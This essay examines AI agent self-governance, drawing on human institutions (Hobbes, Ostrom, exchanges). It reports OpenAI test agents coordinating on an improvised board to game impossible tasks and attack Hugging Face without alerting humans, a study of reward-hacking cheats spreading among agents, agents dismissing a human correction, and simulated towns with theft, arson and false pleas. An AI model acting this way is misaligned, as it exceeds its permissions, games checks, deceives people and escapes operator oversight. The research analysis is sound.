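Much of what the public knows about those agents' conduct comes from two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and drew on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' messages.

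OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Each agent was meant to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task realised that it could leave short messages in a software store that other agents used, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. A few helped each other with the intended solutions, but most worked on a general way to get impossible tasks marked as solved, an aim that OpenAI had not given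 them.

The agents developed conventions to deal with problems that arose from working together. When the board became too crowded to read, one agent set up a personal mailbox, apparently unaware that another agent had tried this five hours earlier and received nothing. This time the idea spread, and one agent's mailbox eventually held 124 items. For shared resources, agents used words such as HOLD, to make others wait, and VETO and STOP, to block a plan or halt work. They also named owners for resources, and only a resource's owner was supposed to change it.

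These conventions sometimes worked well. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar emergency, announced a countdown to give others time to veto the restoration, and then restored the file. The owner thanked the teammate when it returned, and the rule gained an exception by precedent, much as rules do in customary law.

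At other times the agents kept a rule in form only. One announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

Anyone could post on the board under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. One agent, however, seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. A later wave of agents found the board and began signing messages too, so at least one convention outlasted the agents that started it.

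HOLD remained a norm, with no set penalty for breaking it. Wijk and colleagues describe reminders, reproaches and apologies, but no agent whose job was to impose a penalty.

### A coordinator whom nobody appointed

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder sent it a dossier of findings and encouraged it to take over. The newcomer divided the research into several projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received an assignment that traced back to the newcomer.

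It also appointed recruiters. These were long-running agents that looked for others near the end of their budgets and talked them into risky experiments.

The coordinator had the founder's notes, time to keep working and a plan. When hundreds of agents were duplicating one another's efforts, these may have been enough for it to coordinate the others without an office or formal power over them.

An experiment with elected leaders helps separate such influence from control over resources. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, created small worlds in which six agents spent energy every day, earned more by solving scarce tasks and dropped out when their energy ran out. In six worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the tasks. In another six, they held the same elections, but the system assigned the tasks at random, so the winner was a figurehead.

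Zhang and Shang measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member has everything. They averaged the coefficients for tasks and for energy over the life of each world. Giving leaders real power over tasks raised this average by 0.085, mainly because energy was shared less equally. These leaders gave themselves more of the work, and in three cases agents traded votes for access to tasks, which never happened under figureheads. But leaders with real power also left fewer days without assigned work and shortened the longest period an agent went without any.

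The researchers had supplied the elections, so only the agents' use of them emerged without design. Still, the result suggests that agents respond to what a leader can do for them or to them. The coordinator on the message board could not withhold anyone's task, and its influence depended on whether others were willing to go along. When the attack on Hugging Face began, other agents became the main organisers of the attack.

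### Sacrifices and refusals

The standard theory of shared goods predicts free-riding on such a board, since an agent could read the others' discoveries and contribute nothing. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of it. Agents answered questions, built tools they didn't need themselves and risked their own tasks in experiments that could help only the others. One volunteered for a test that might end its run and never posted again, and the others then warned against repeating it. Another promised to take part in an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to delay by two hours. The second agent relented after a third told it that its score was already lost, that the result could save hundreds of others, and "please honor commit."

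These sacrifices were smaller than they sound, because many volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their chances of passing or had little budget left. One agent proposed a whole line of experiments, then withdrew from its own just minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high for the benefit.

On July 10, agents found credentials for Hugging Face, and by the next morning they had a way into its systems. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% joined it, and about 700 joined in total. Most hoped to learn how OpenAI's test scored them, and only some were following orders. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring, 25 were acting on an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help the others. The investigators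 did not have time to check these labels closely.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its stolen access. A more typical agent also saw that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it." No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. Some worried agents wrote to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

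In the clearest case of mutual restraint, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first obeyed. The vetoing agent was apparently the same one that had found the way into Hugging Face, so it was enforcing a scruple while helping to lead an attack that OpenAI would never have approved. A population of agents can therefore have working norms, and even something like consciences, without serving its operator's purposes.

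### How far the order was unaided

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that these agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. Birds in a flock react to their neighbours, but members of a tribe also copy their peers, imitate those with prestige and maintain institutions that keep the group going. Morris sees all three habits in July's agents and thinks they arose spontaneously, in the order humans evolved them.

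The comparison is apt in some respects, but "spontaneously" is too strong. Although nobody designed the board, its conventions or its coordinator, OpenAI's training had unintentionally made the agents inclined to create them. OpenAI says the internal research model behind most of the activity had been trained to persist and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues put that model's share of the agents involved at about 95%. Agents had already begun leaving one another notes in the software store during training in May, and training reinforced the use of such improvised channels. When OpenAI replaced the store on July 6, it erased an earlier board, but the agents had built new ones by July 8.

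The incident shows that agents can organise on a large scale for ends that their operator rejects, but not how often they would. OpenAI calls it an outlier and has an obvious interest in doing so, but the conditions were unusual. The agents had impossible tasks and could work for days, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. In a later test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products cut the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

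It also can't show how agents from rival developers would behave, since nearly all of these ran on two OpenAI models. The order on the board may not have been durable either. Many agents, including the attack's main organisers, stopped at the same moment on July 12, probably because something outside shut them down. There was no similar population without a message board for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the attack was due to cooperation and how much to the persistence of individual agents. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they warn that it may have exaggerated the agents' coordination.

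Group opinion has also prevailed over human correction in a more ordinary setting. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, where 27 agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. In a game with hidden saboteurs, the agents voted out one member after a technical failure. The next day an administrator told them the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the member had falsely claimed technical problems. On another occasion, the agents spent a day searching for a document they had made up, and when humans told them it didn't exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them.

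Kozobarich reports that the agents usually accept correction. These anecdotes come from a project without controls, so they can't establish how often agreement among agents overrides what a human says. But they suggest that the problem isn't confined to one model or to impossible tests.

### How one cheat becomes the custom

Controlled experiments can show whether agents pick up bad conduct from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so no correct program could pass all the tests. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent would fail the faulty test or report it, while a cheating agent would write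 code to pass it. In teams, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

| What the agent faced | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |
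| A network of 256 agents, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| A network of 256 agents, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

The figures come from different experiments, most of them with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models followed the same pattern less strongly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which shows that cheating does not always spread. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models copy cheats more often may depend on the setting.

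Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but in one, teams began with an empty record and 33% of agents still cheated in the first round. The likely cause was a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents apparently took this neutral description as permission to cheat. When Vaid gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents saw an empty record without the sentence, only 4 of 68 did.

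Permission explains some of the copying, but a teammate's cheat also shows agents working code for a test that every honest attempt fails. That would explain why a third of agents copied a cheat even when a reviewer had rejected it. But when the code was identical and only the label changed, agents copied accepted cheats much more often. The custom therefore grew partly from the agents' imitation of one another and partly from an automatic check that humans had built badly.

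The networks had no such labels. Each agent worked through several rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one persistent cheat in every network, along with 64 honest agents. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Vaid chose where to plant the first cheat but not which agents would later have a cheating neighbour. Part of the gap between 44% and 2% may therefore be because some problems lead to more cheating than others.

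Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating in the networks was 12% instead of 30%. In small teams with one cheat and no labels, one warning cut the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Warnings had much less effect once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

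The habit was strong but often short-lived. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though they could no longer see any teammate's work, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. These results suggest that what agents can see of past work strongly affects whether they cheat, but Vaid has not yet tested the obvious remedy of removing rejected cheats from the shared record.

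## What human institutions suggest, and where the comparison fails

The agents on OpenAI's message board had conventions and a coordinator, and they occasionally showed scruples, but none of them was responsible for punishing anyone. Political theorists have long disagreed about whether people can keep order this way. Thomas Hobbes thought they could not. Elinor Ostrom found communities that managed without an outside ruler to police them, though they still depended on outside authorities in other ways.

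### Hobbes and the sovereign

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars. He argues that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, so nobody is strong enough to be safe. Two people who want the same thing become rivals, and each has a reason to strike first because the other may be planning to. Promises do not solve this, because whoever keeps their side first cannot be sure the other will. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote. His solution was for everyone to authorise a sovereign, either one person or an assembly, to make laws, judge disputes and punish. The subjects make this agreement with one another and not with the sovereign, so in Hobbes's view the sovereign cannot break it, and the subjects have no right to punish or replace the sovereign.

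Hobbes also asked why bees and ants live together without such a power. One of his answers was that their private good is the same as the common good, while people compete. The 16 copies of Claude that wrote a compiler are like the bees in this respect, but agents that bargain for rival owners are more like people.

In most agent populations, someone already has the power to enforce rules. A platform's owner can suspend any account and an operator can switch off its own agent, and neither needs the agents' consent. Hobbes explains why such power might be useful, but his theory offers little protection against an owner who abuses it.

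### Eight principles and a water court

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom found eight features that long-lived, self-governing communities had in common. One of her cases was the farmland around Valencia, in eastern Spain. There, 84 farmers met in a monastery in 1435 to write rules for two irrigation canals, basing many of the rules on older customs. Their successors still share the canals under rules of their own.

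| Design principle | How the farmers met it |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Land that had irrigation before 1238 has a right to canal water |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Separate procedures cover abundance, ordinary low water and drought |
| Users can help to change the rules | Farmers on each canal meet to revise rules and elect officials |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Guards patrol under an elected official, who must farm land on the canal |
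| Sanctions that start small and grow | Fines depend on the gravity of the offence |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | A water court sits every Thursday, without lawyers |
| Outside governments accept the users' right to organise | Governments leave the farmers free to make their own rules |
| In larger systems, several nested layers of organisation | Seven canals coordinate through a joint committee, within local, regional and national government |

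When water is low, it passes along each canal in a fixed order. A farmer opens his gate when the water arrives, takes what his crops need and closes the gate. A farmer who isn't ready misses his turn, so the next in line is usually waiting nearby, keen to see the first one finish. Farmers therefore monitor each other while waiting for water, which removes much of the temptation to leave monitoring to others.

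Surviving records from Castellón, which had a very similar system, list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 200 a year were for taking water illegally. The town had roughly 1,000 irrigators, each with perhaps 25 chances a year to steal, so Ostrom put the recorded rate of theft at 0.8% of opportunities. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if they caught only one in four, the farmers kept to the rules about 97% of the time.

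The fines were tiny, "a few pennies at the most", although the rules allowed much larger ones. If farmers had only weighed gains against penalties, such small fines should have deterred almost nobody in a dry year, when stolen water could save a crop. Ostrom's explanation was that each farmer had committed to following the rules as long as most others did. Guards mattered largely because they reassured honest farmers that nobody was taking advantage of them. A small fine was enough to remind a neighbour of the rules, and a large one might have caused resentment if the neighbour was desperate. Repeat offenders could face heavier penalties, which rose as far as banishment in Japanese villages that shared mountain forests.

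Ostrom called her list of principles "still quite speculative" and declined to call any of them necessary. She had drawn the list from institutions that survived, although she then compared them with ones that failed. Eight years later, in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998), she reported that other scholars had found the principles basically sound.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

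Valencia's farmers could both talk to and fine one another, so their history can't show how much each contributed. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, separated the two in experiments whose title answers Hobbes. In every round, each participant divided a budget of tokens between a safe investment with a fixed return and a shared pool. The pool's return fell as the group put more into it, so people who each chased the higher return could ruin it for everyone. Ostrom gives the results as a share of the most the group could have earned, for participants with 25 tokens a round:

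| What participants could do | Share of the maximum return |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 39% before costs; the costs cancelled the gain |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% before costs, 69% after |
| Talk and adopt their own system of fines (four groups) | 93% |
| Have the same opportunity but decline it (two groups) | 56% |

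People paid to punish others, and often too much, although standard game theory predicted that neither talk nor fines would make any difference. Some who were fined retaliated against low investors, whom they suspected of fining them.

Talk worked better, partly because it let people scold one another. The complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make a defector return to the agreement, even though nobody knew who the defector was. Participants broke their promises in 13% of decisions. When they had only 10 tokens each, and so less to gain from cheating, they broke them in 5%, and talk alone raised their returns from 37% to nearly 100%. Hobbes was therefore wrong that unenforced promises are worthless, though they were less effective when people had more to gain by breaking them.

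The 93% figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from four groups of experienced participants who had chosen to adopt fines, and the two groups that declined may have been less cooperative to begin with. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports a later experiment by Ostrom and others, in which people moved figures around a screen to collect shared tokens. Talking again worked better than penalties.

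These groups also had a kind of outside authority. Participants chose whom to punish, but the experimenters decided who took part, kept the accounts and subtracted every fine from the offender's earnings.

### The outside authority in Ostrom's principles

People who cite Ostrom in favour of self-rule often leave out her seventh and eighth principles. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work stresses that insiders monitor and enforce rules better than outsiders. Her field cases support this, since no government was present enough in them to enforce the rules day to day. But Ostrom also argued that fishers, for example, could enforce their own rules only if officials gave those rules at least minimal recognition. Otherwise, anyone who disliked a rule could ask the government to overturn it.

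The authorities sometimes did more than that. In Murcia, south of Valencia, the mayor presides over the farmers' water court and breaks ties. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom later challenged the presumption that governments "always do a better job than users" in protecting shared resources, but this does not imply that users can do without a government.

Governments can also damage shared resources. During the 1950s and 1960s, many developing countries nationalised their forests and water. Local limits on use lost their legal force, and the governments lacked the staff to replace them, so in practice anyone could take what they liked. In California, the law encouraged people to drain the groundwater under Los Angeles. Someone who openly pumped water that others were already using could gain a right superior to theirs after more than five years. Water producers in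 three basins later repaired much of the damage by negotiating settlements of their water rights.

A group that gets too little help from the authorities may govern itself, but not always in a way outsiders would want. *Covenants without the Sword?*, a comparison of prisons around the world, finds that inmates create their own institutions where official governance is insufficient. Depending on the size and make-up of the prison population, they may rely on ostracism or gangs.

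Human experience therefore gives little support to the idea that agents could govern themselves without a state behind them. It better supports a division of labour in which users do much of the watching and enforcing, while outside authorities recognise the users' rules and deal with problems too large for users to handle. Ostrom called a system with several overlapping authorities polycentric.

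### Brokers who police brokers

Securities exchanges have a similar division of labour, but with much closer public supervision. In 1792, 24 New York brokers agreed to charge customers a commission of at least a quarter of one per cent and to give one another preference in trading. Their association grew into the New York Stock Exchange, which wrote its own rules and disciplined its own members. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let American exchanges keep these jobs under the supervision of a new federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An exchange must now enforce its own rules and federal securities law against its members. It must file rule changes with the SEC, which can reject them. Members can appeal to the SEC against a penalty, and the SEC can punish an exchange that neglects its duties.

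The arrangement uses the brokers' knowledge of their own trade, and the industry pays much of the cost of monitoring. But it did not quickly stop the brokers from serving themselves. Fixed commissions lasted until 1975, more than 40 years after public supervision began.

For the brokers, those commissions were a success of self-governance. The group had a clear membership and an agreed rule, and it could punish a member who undercut the others. Ostrom's principles describe how groups sustain cooperation, which a cartel needs as much as a fishery does. The laboratory efficiency figures also count only the participants' earnings, so a population of selling agents could score 100% while overcharging every buyer. Someone outside the group therefore has to judge the purpose of its cooperation.

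### Members that can be copied

Human institutions often depend on lasting identities, reputations and reciprocity. Törnberg warns that AI agents may lack these because operators can copy, replace or reconfigure them. He also warns that agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways.

Copying undermines limits on membership. If every agent in a fishery gets the same quota, an operator can double its share by launching a second copy. Japanese villages faced a similar problem and gave rights in the shared forest to households rather than individuals, so a large family gained no advantage, and a household could not split in two without the village's permission. Similarly, quotas for agents could go to their operators. Someone would then need to know who the operators are and which of them are secretly the same company, which the agents are poorly placed to find out.

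Renaming undermines sanctions that grow with each offence. Castellón's guards could tell a first offence from a fifth because farmers stayed on their land. An operator can retire an agent with a bad record and bring it back under a new name, so that its next offence is treated as its first. The cryptographic signatures that agents used in July solve only part of this problem. They show that two messages came from someone with the same key, but anyone can create a second key.

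Fines are also harder to use as a deterrent for agents. A farmer remembered paying a fine and was poorer for it, but an agent may begin its next task with no record of the last one, and its operator pays the fine. The fine can still work if the operator responds by correcting or replacing the agent. It might also work on the agent directly if the rules are in its instructions and its training makes it care about penalties, but experiments that punished agents have given discouraging results. Deterrence is weaker too when an agent has little future to protect, as was true of many of the agents that took risks for the others in July. Ostrom thought that people cooperate more readily when they expect to depend on a resource for years.

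Monitoring is weaker when the agents share a model. In Valencia's system, two farmers with opposing interests watch each other, and each uses his own judgement. If copies of one model fill both roles, the watcher may overlook whatever the other agent overlooked, or find the same excuse persuasive. Törnberg recommends choosing evaluators from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each evaluator's judgement before it sees the others'.

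AI agents also act faster than human institutions. A court that sat every Thursday would have met only once while OpenAI's agents built their message board and attacked Hugging Face.

To address the identity problem, Törnberg proposes holding operators accountable and recording what each agent did and which model it used. MoltJournal, an experimental journal for research agents that Törnberg designed and runs, applies this to peer review. Under its principle of reciprocal evaluation, operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers, so an operator can't escape its share of the reviewing by replacing an agent. The scheme could still reward careless reviews or operators that trade favours, so Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews.

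Other differences make agents easier to govern than people. Software can record everything an agent does on a platform, which is far cheaper than sending guards along a canal. Researchers can also run matched populations under different rules, which no one could do with Valencia. Törnberg wants researchers to treat principles from human history as hypotheses and test them this way.

### Ostrom's experiment with language models

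Hugo Dante rebuilt the 1992 experiment with language-model agents and reports in *Behavior in Silico* that they reproduced its central results. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for governing agent economies through contracts on a blockchain, gives a more mixed account of Dante's work. According to that paper, the agents reached 100% efficiency when they had both agreements and sanctions, but failed when they could only talk.

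If that is right, the agents differed from people on perhaps the most important point. Talk alone raised people's returns from −3% to 62%, which was the main evidence against Hobbes. Agents that keep their promises only under threat of a fine would fit his theory better than Ostrom's.

One replication can't settle this, especially since other agents seem to benefit from talking. In the GovSim fishery, which had no fines, agents overfished more without their monthly conversation. But they could see one another's catches, so promises were easier to check than in the 1992 talk experiments, where participants learned only the group's total. The perfect score is also hard to interpret, because language models' training data probably includes accounts of Ostrom's experiments, and the models may calculate the best investment more easily than people do.

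*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* raises the more general problem that researchers have no sound method for turning studies of people into studies of agents. They have to choose a model, design its workflow and make many other decisions, any of which may affect the result. Dante's later robustness tests vary several of these choices, including the model family and the prompts, which is a sensible way to find out how much they matter.

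The human benchmark for agents can also be misleading if it combines results from groups that played under different conditions. Ruan and Zhang summarise Ostrom's results as a rise from 37% without communication to 97–100% with repeated communication and self-imposed sanctions. By Ostrom's account, the groups that started at 37% had 10 tokens each and came close to 100% through communication alone, while the groups that chose their own fines had 25 tokens and reached 93%.

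### Seven governments as software

A different approach is to copy the structure of a government. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, turned seven historical states into ways of organising a team of agents and compared them with a single agent working alone. They ran each arrangement with three models on 23 office and research tasks, such as managing a calendar or drafting an email, and scored every task from 0 to 1. These are the average scores, as percentages:

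| Arrangement | How work moves | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han China | Down a line of specialists, with a monitor | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet party-state | Down a line of specialists | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol Empire | Down a longer line | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang China | A reviewer can return the plan; six ministries then carry it out | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
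| United States | Through five checks, any of which can end the task | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan | Four domains work in parallel | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | Seven citizens vote on a proposal | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

The best arrangement was different for each model. The Tang China design came first with MiniMax and last with Gemini. With Kimi, the Tang reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without an approval. The design included an imperial override for such deadlocks, but it evidently did not resolve these. The American design avoided repeated revision because a rejection ended the task, but this left many tasks without a score.

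Fei and colleagues conclude that structure strongly affects performance, and that the gap between the best and worst institution exceeds 57 percentage points with every model. With MiniMax, however, the single agent did worst, and the gap among the seven institutions was 45 points. On a second set of 104 harder tasks, the gaps shrank to between 8 and 12 points, and a simple line of specialists did best with all three models. Kimi, the weakest model on the first test, was the strongest on the second. Fei and colleagues think the two tests measure different abilities, but something incidental, such as the required answer format, could also have lowered Kimi's first scores.

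Each figure comes from one run, so luck may explain some of the smaller differences. The prompts also gave each agent a persona suited to its institution, so the arrangements differed in more than structure. More importantly for governance, all the agents in a run were working on the same task for the same user. None had a rival owner or a private reason to cheat, and Fei and colleagues measured how well the teams worked, not whether they followed any rules. The study is therefore better evidence about organising work than about the problems that concerned Hobbes and Ostrom. It does show that independent review, a familiar safeguard, can fail badly when the agents doing the work can't satisfy the reviewer.

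### A checklist of sixteen institutions

The sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and pass on its values. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, divides each of these four functions into four institutions, and the resulting 16 institutions into 64 smaller functions. Ruan found at most 19% of these 64 functions in the network of software and services around OpenClaw, which includes Moltbook. Technical infrastructure was fairly common, but working political institutions and shared values were almost absent.

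This is a useful way to look for gaps, but a low score shows only that agents lack something on Parsons's list, not that they need it. For example, agents may not need kinship and socialisation, one of the sixteen institutions, because developers largely shape their values before they join a society. Parsons also assumed that societies tend to hold together, but Ruan accepts that competitive agents may learn to deceive and treat institutions as obstacles. Ruan calls the scheme a "design specification" and not a "behavioral prediction", so agents could have all sixteen institutions and still ignore them.

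## Letting agents write their own rules

Two experiments in 2026 gave agents some of the political institutions that Ruan found missing from today's networks. In one, agents lived in a simulated town and could amend its constitution. In the other, they managed a fishery and passed laws written as computer programs. The theoretical arguments for self-governance are older, and their supporters mostly had in mind groups that included people.

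### The case in theory

One argument for letting agents write their own rules is that they know things a distant rule-maker does not. In *Self-governing systems*, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) describe a data centre where one agent's job is to finish more work, so it wants as many processors running as possible, and another's is to save energy, so it wants them off. The two agents can see the current workload and energy use, so they are probably better placed to find a compromise than a manager writing a fixed rule. They will also be the first to notice when the compromise stops working. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober doubt that a self-governing system can last unless it adapts, so they want its members to be able to change the rules while it runs. They even want the rules to be breakable, because a breach sometimes shows that a rule needs changing.

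In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), software engineer Rahul Chandel argues for self-governing AI on grounds of speed. His team ran a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, while legal and compliance reviews of each new algorithm took weeks. He wants software to interpret and enforce policies itself "within preset ethical and regulatory parameters", with kill switches and a way to escalate to human review. A reader objected that this was like letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. A reply, apparently from Chandel, explained that humans would define the rules and the AI would only carry them out. On that reading, the proposal is external governance with automatic enforcement, despite its title. Speed is a good reason to automate monitoring and enforcement, which can involve millions of decisions,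 but a weaker reason to let agents write the rules, since few populations need new rules that quickly.

Members of a group may also follow rules better if they made them. This perhaps happened in Ostrom's laboratory experiments, in groups that chose their own fines. Nobody knows whether the same is true of AI agents. An agent that begins each task with no memory of the vote has little reason to treat the result as binding.

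Pitt, Mertzani and Ober worry that the systems they describe may be subject to the "iron law of oligarchy", the idea that any organisation, however democratic at first, tends to come under the control of a few members who run it for themselves. They also warn that rules tend to become paradoxical and inconsistent if members can change them without restriction, and that people who judge performance by a number often end up optimising the number instead of performance. They therefore want members to choose, change and enforce rules only within set limits.

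They also worry about harm to the people involved. In a shared office, an agent trying to save energy might keep turning off the heating while the staff keep turning it back on. An AI that seems to work for a group's members may actually serve someone outside the group.

Much of their case rests on human dignity and consent, and they hold that human values take priority so long as AI systems are not persons. One of the usual reasons for self-rule is that people have some claim to make the rules they live under, whether or not they make them well. If agents are not persons, that reason doesn't apply to a society made up only of agents, and the case for letting them write their own rules depends on whether those rules work.

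### Five towns with one constitution

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents, more than 40 places to visit and more than 120 tools. In four of the towns, all ten agents used the same model, with a different model in each town. The fifth town mixed those four models. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in all five.

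Each agent began with three credits and steadily lost energy. It needed credits to recharge and died if its energy reached zero. Agents earned credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on the awards. They could also give credits away or steal them.

The constitution began with five short articles. One treated silence as a breach of civic duty, but the next permitted it. Any agent could propose a change, which passed if 70% of all agents supported it. In a town of ten, that meant the proposer and six others. Agents could also amend the article containing the 70% rule, so the constitution allowed the kind of open-ended self-modification that Pitt, Mertzani and Ober warn about.

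A successful vote could change the text, create or remove an agent, add a tool that an agent had written, allocate shared resources or alter important settings of the simulation. A separate AI agent called the Town Hall Administrator, which the residents could not see, reviewed proposals for clarity and duplication and carried out the successful ones.

Violence, theft and arson were illegal but possible. Agents could report crimes at the town's police station, but *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) explains that reports had no effect and that no crime led to punishment. Emergence AI designed the town this way to see whether agents would follow shared rules without enforcement. Agents could act against an offender only by taking revenge or passing a proposal.

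| Town | Alive after 15 days | Votes in favour | Articles added | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 98% | 32 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Between 55% and 85% | 12 | Rose throughout |
| Mixed | 3 | About 55% | 15 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes cast | 0 | Little |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | High, on few proposals | 0 | Extreme |

The Claude town passed twelve measures on its first day, including a tax on inactivity, a requirement that public research claims be testable and a system of reputation scores. Over the whole run, its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. They voted in favour 98% of the time, although their instructions told them not to "simply vote 'for' everything." Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, but they take the number of votes as evidence of real engagement. The 98% figure may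 also understate dissent, because a proposal passed automatically once six other agents had backed it, so an opponent who came late may never have voted.

Some of these law-abiding agents still lied to their neighbours. They said they had no credits left and would soon shut down, but the town's ledger showed that they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false appeals in the Claude town, more than in any other town, though they counted a lie told to five neighbours as five appeals.

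In the Grok town, an agent named Blackbox punched another agent, Anchor, within hours of the start, and Anchor immediately hit back. Five agents had broken the law by the end of the first day, and all ten were dead within four days. Fortune (2026) reports 183 crimes. The residents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the only deal confirmed to have gone through was a trade of one vote for another.

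The GPT-5-mini town also died out. Its agents made proposals but never voted on them. Since there was little violence and no vote to remove anyone, the agents presumably ran out of energy.

The Gemini town had the healthiest votes by the researchers' measure, with enough support to pass proposals and enough opposition to suggest real debate. But crime there rose from the first day to the last, so a town's voting figures seem to be a poor guide to whether its members keep the law.

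In the mixed town, two agents running on Gemini committed 216 of the 237 offences. One of them, Flora, twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, though the agent with the same role in the all-Claude town had broken no rules. A complaint to the police would have achieved nothing. Only the mixed town seriously tried to replace its dead. The Town Hall marked a proposal to create a new member, Lux, as implemented, and two residents published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared.

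So towns with the same constitution can end up orderly or ruined, depending on the model. Lawmaking may have had little to do with the peace in the Claude town, since its agents committed no crimes at any point, even in the first hours, when they had barely begun to make laws. Akkil and colleagues also had no Claude town without a Town Hall for comparison. They counted the articles that agents passed but did not test whether agents obeyed them, so it is unclear whether agents follow their own rules better than rules set by others.

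The prompts also encouraged some of the trouble. Every agent was told that it could restore its influence by asserting dominance, for example by punching or intimidating others, and then that violence was criminal. Anchor was the town's "conflict mediator", but its role description included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggestions for physical confrontations. Every town had the same prompts, so the prompts alone cannot explain why the Grok town collapsed and the Claude town did not. But because of them, the amount of violence is a poor guide to what these models would do under ordinary instructions.

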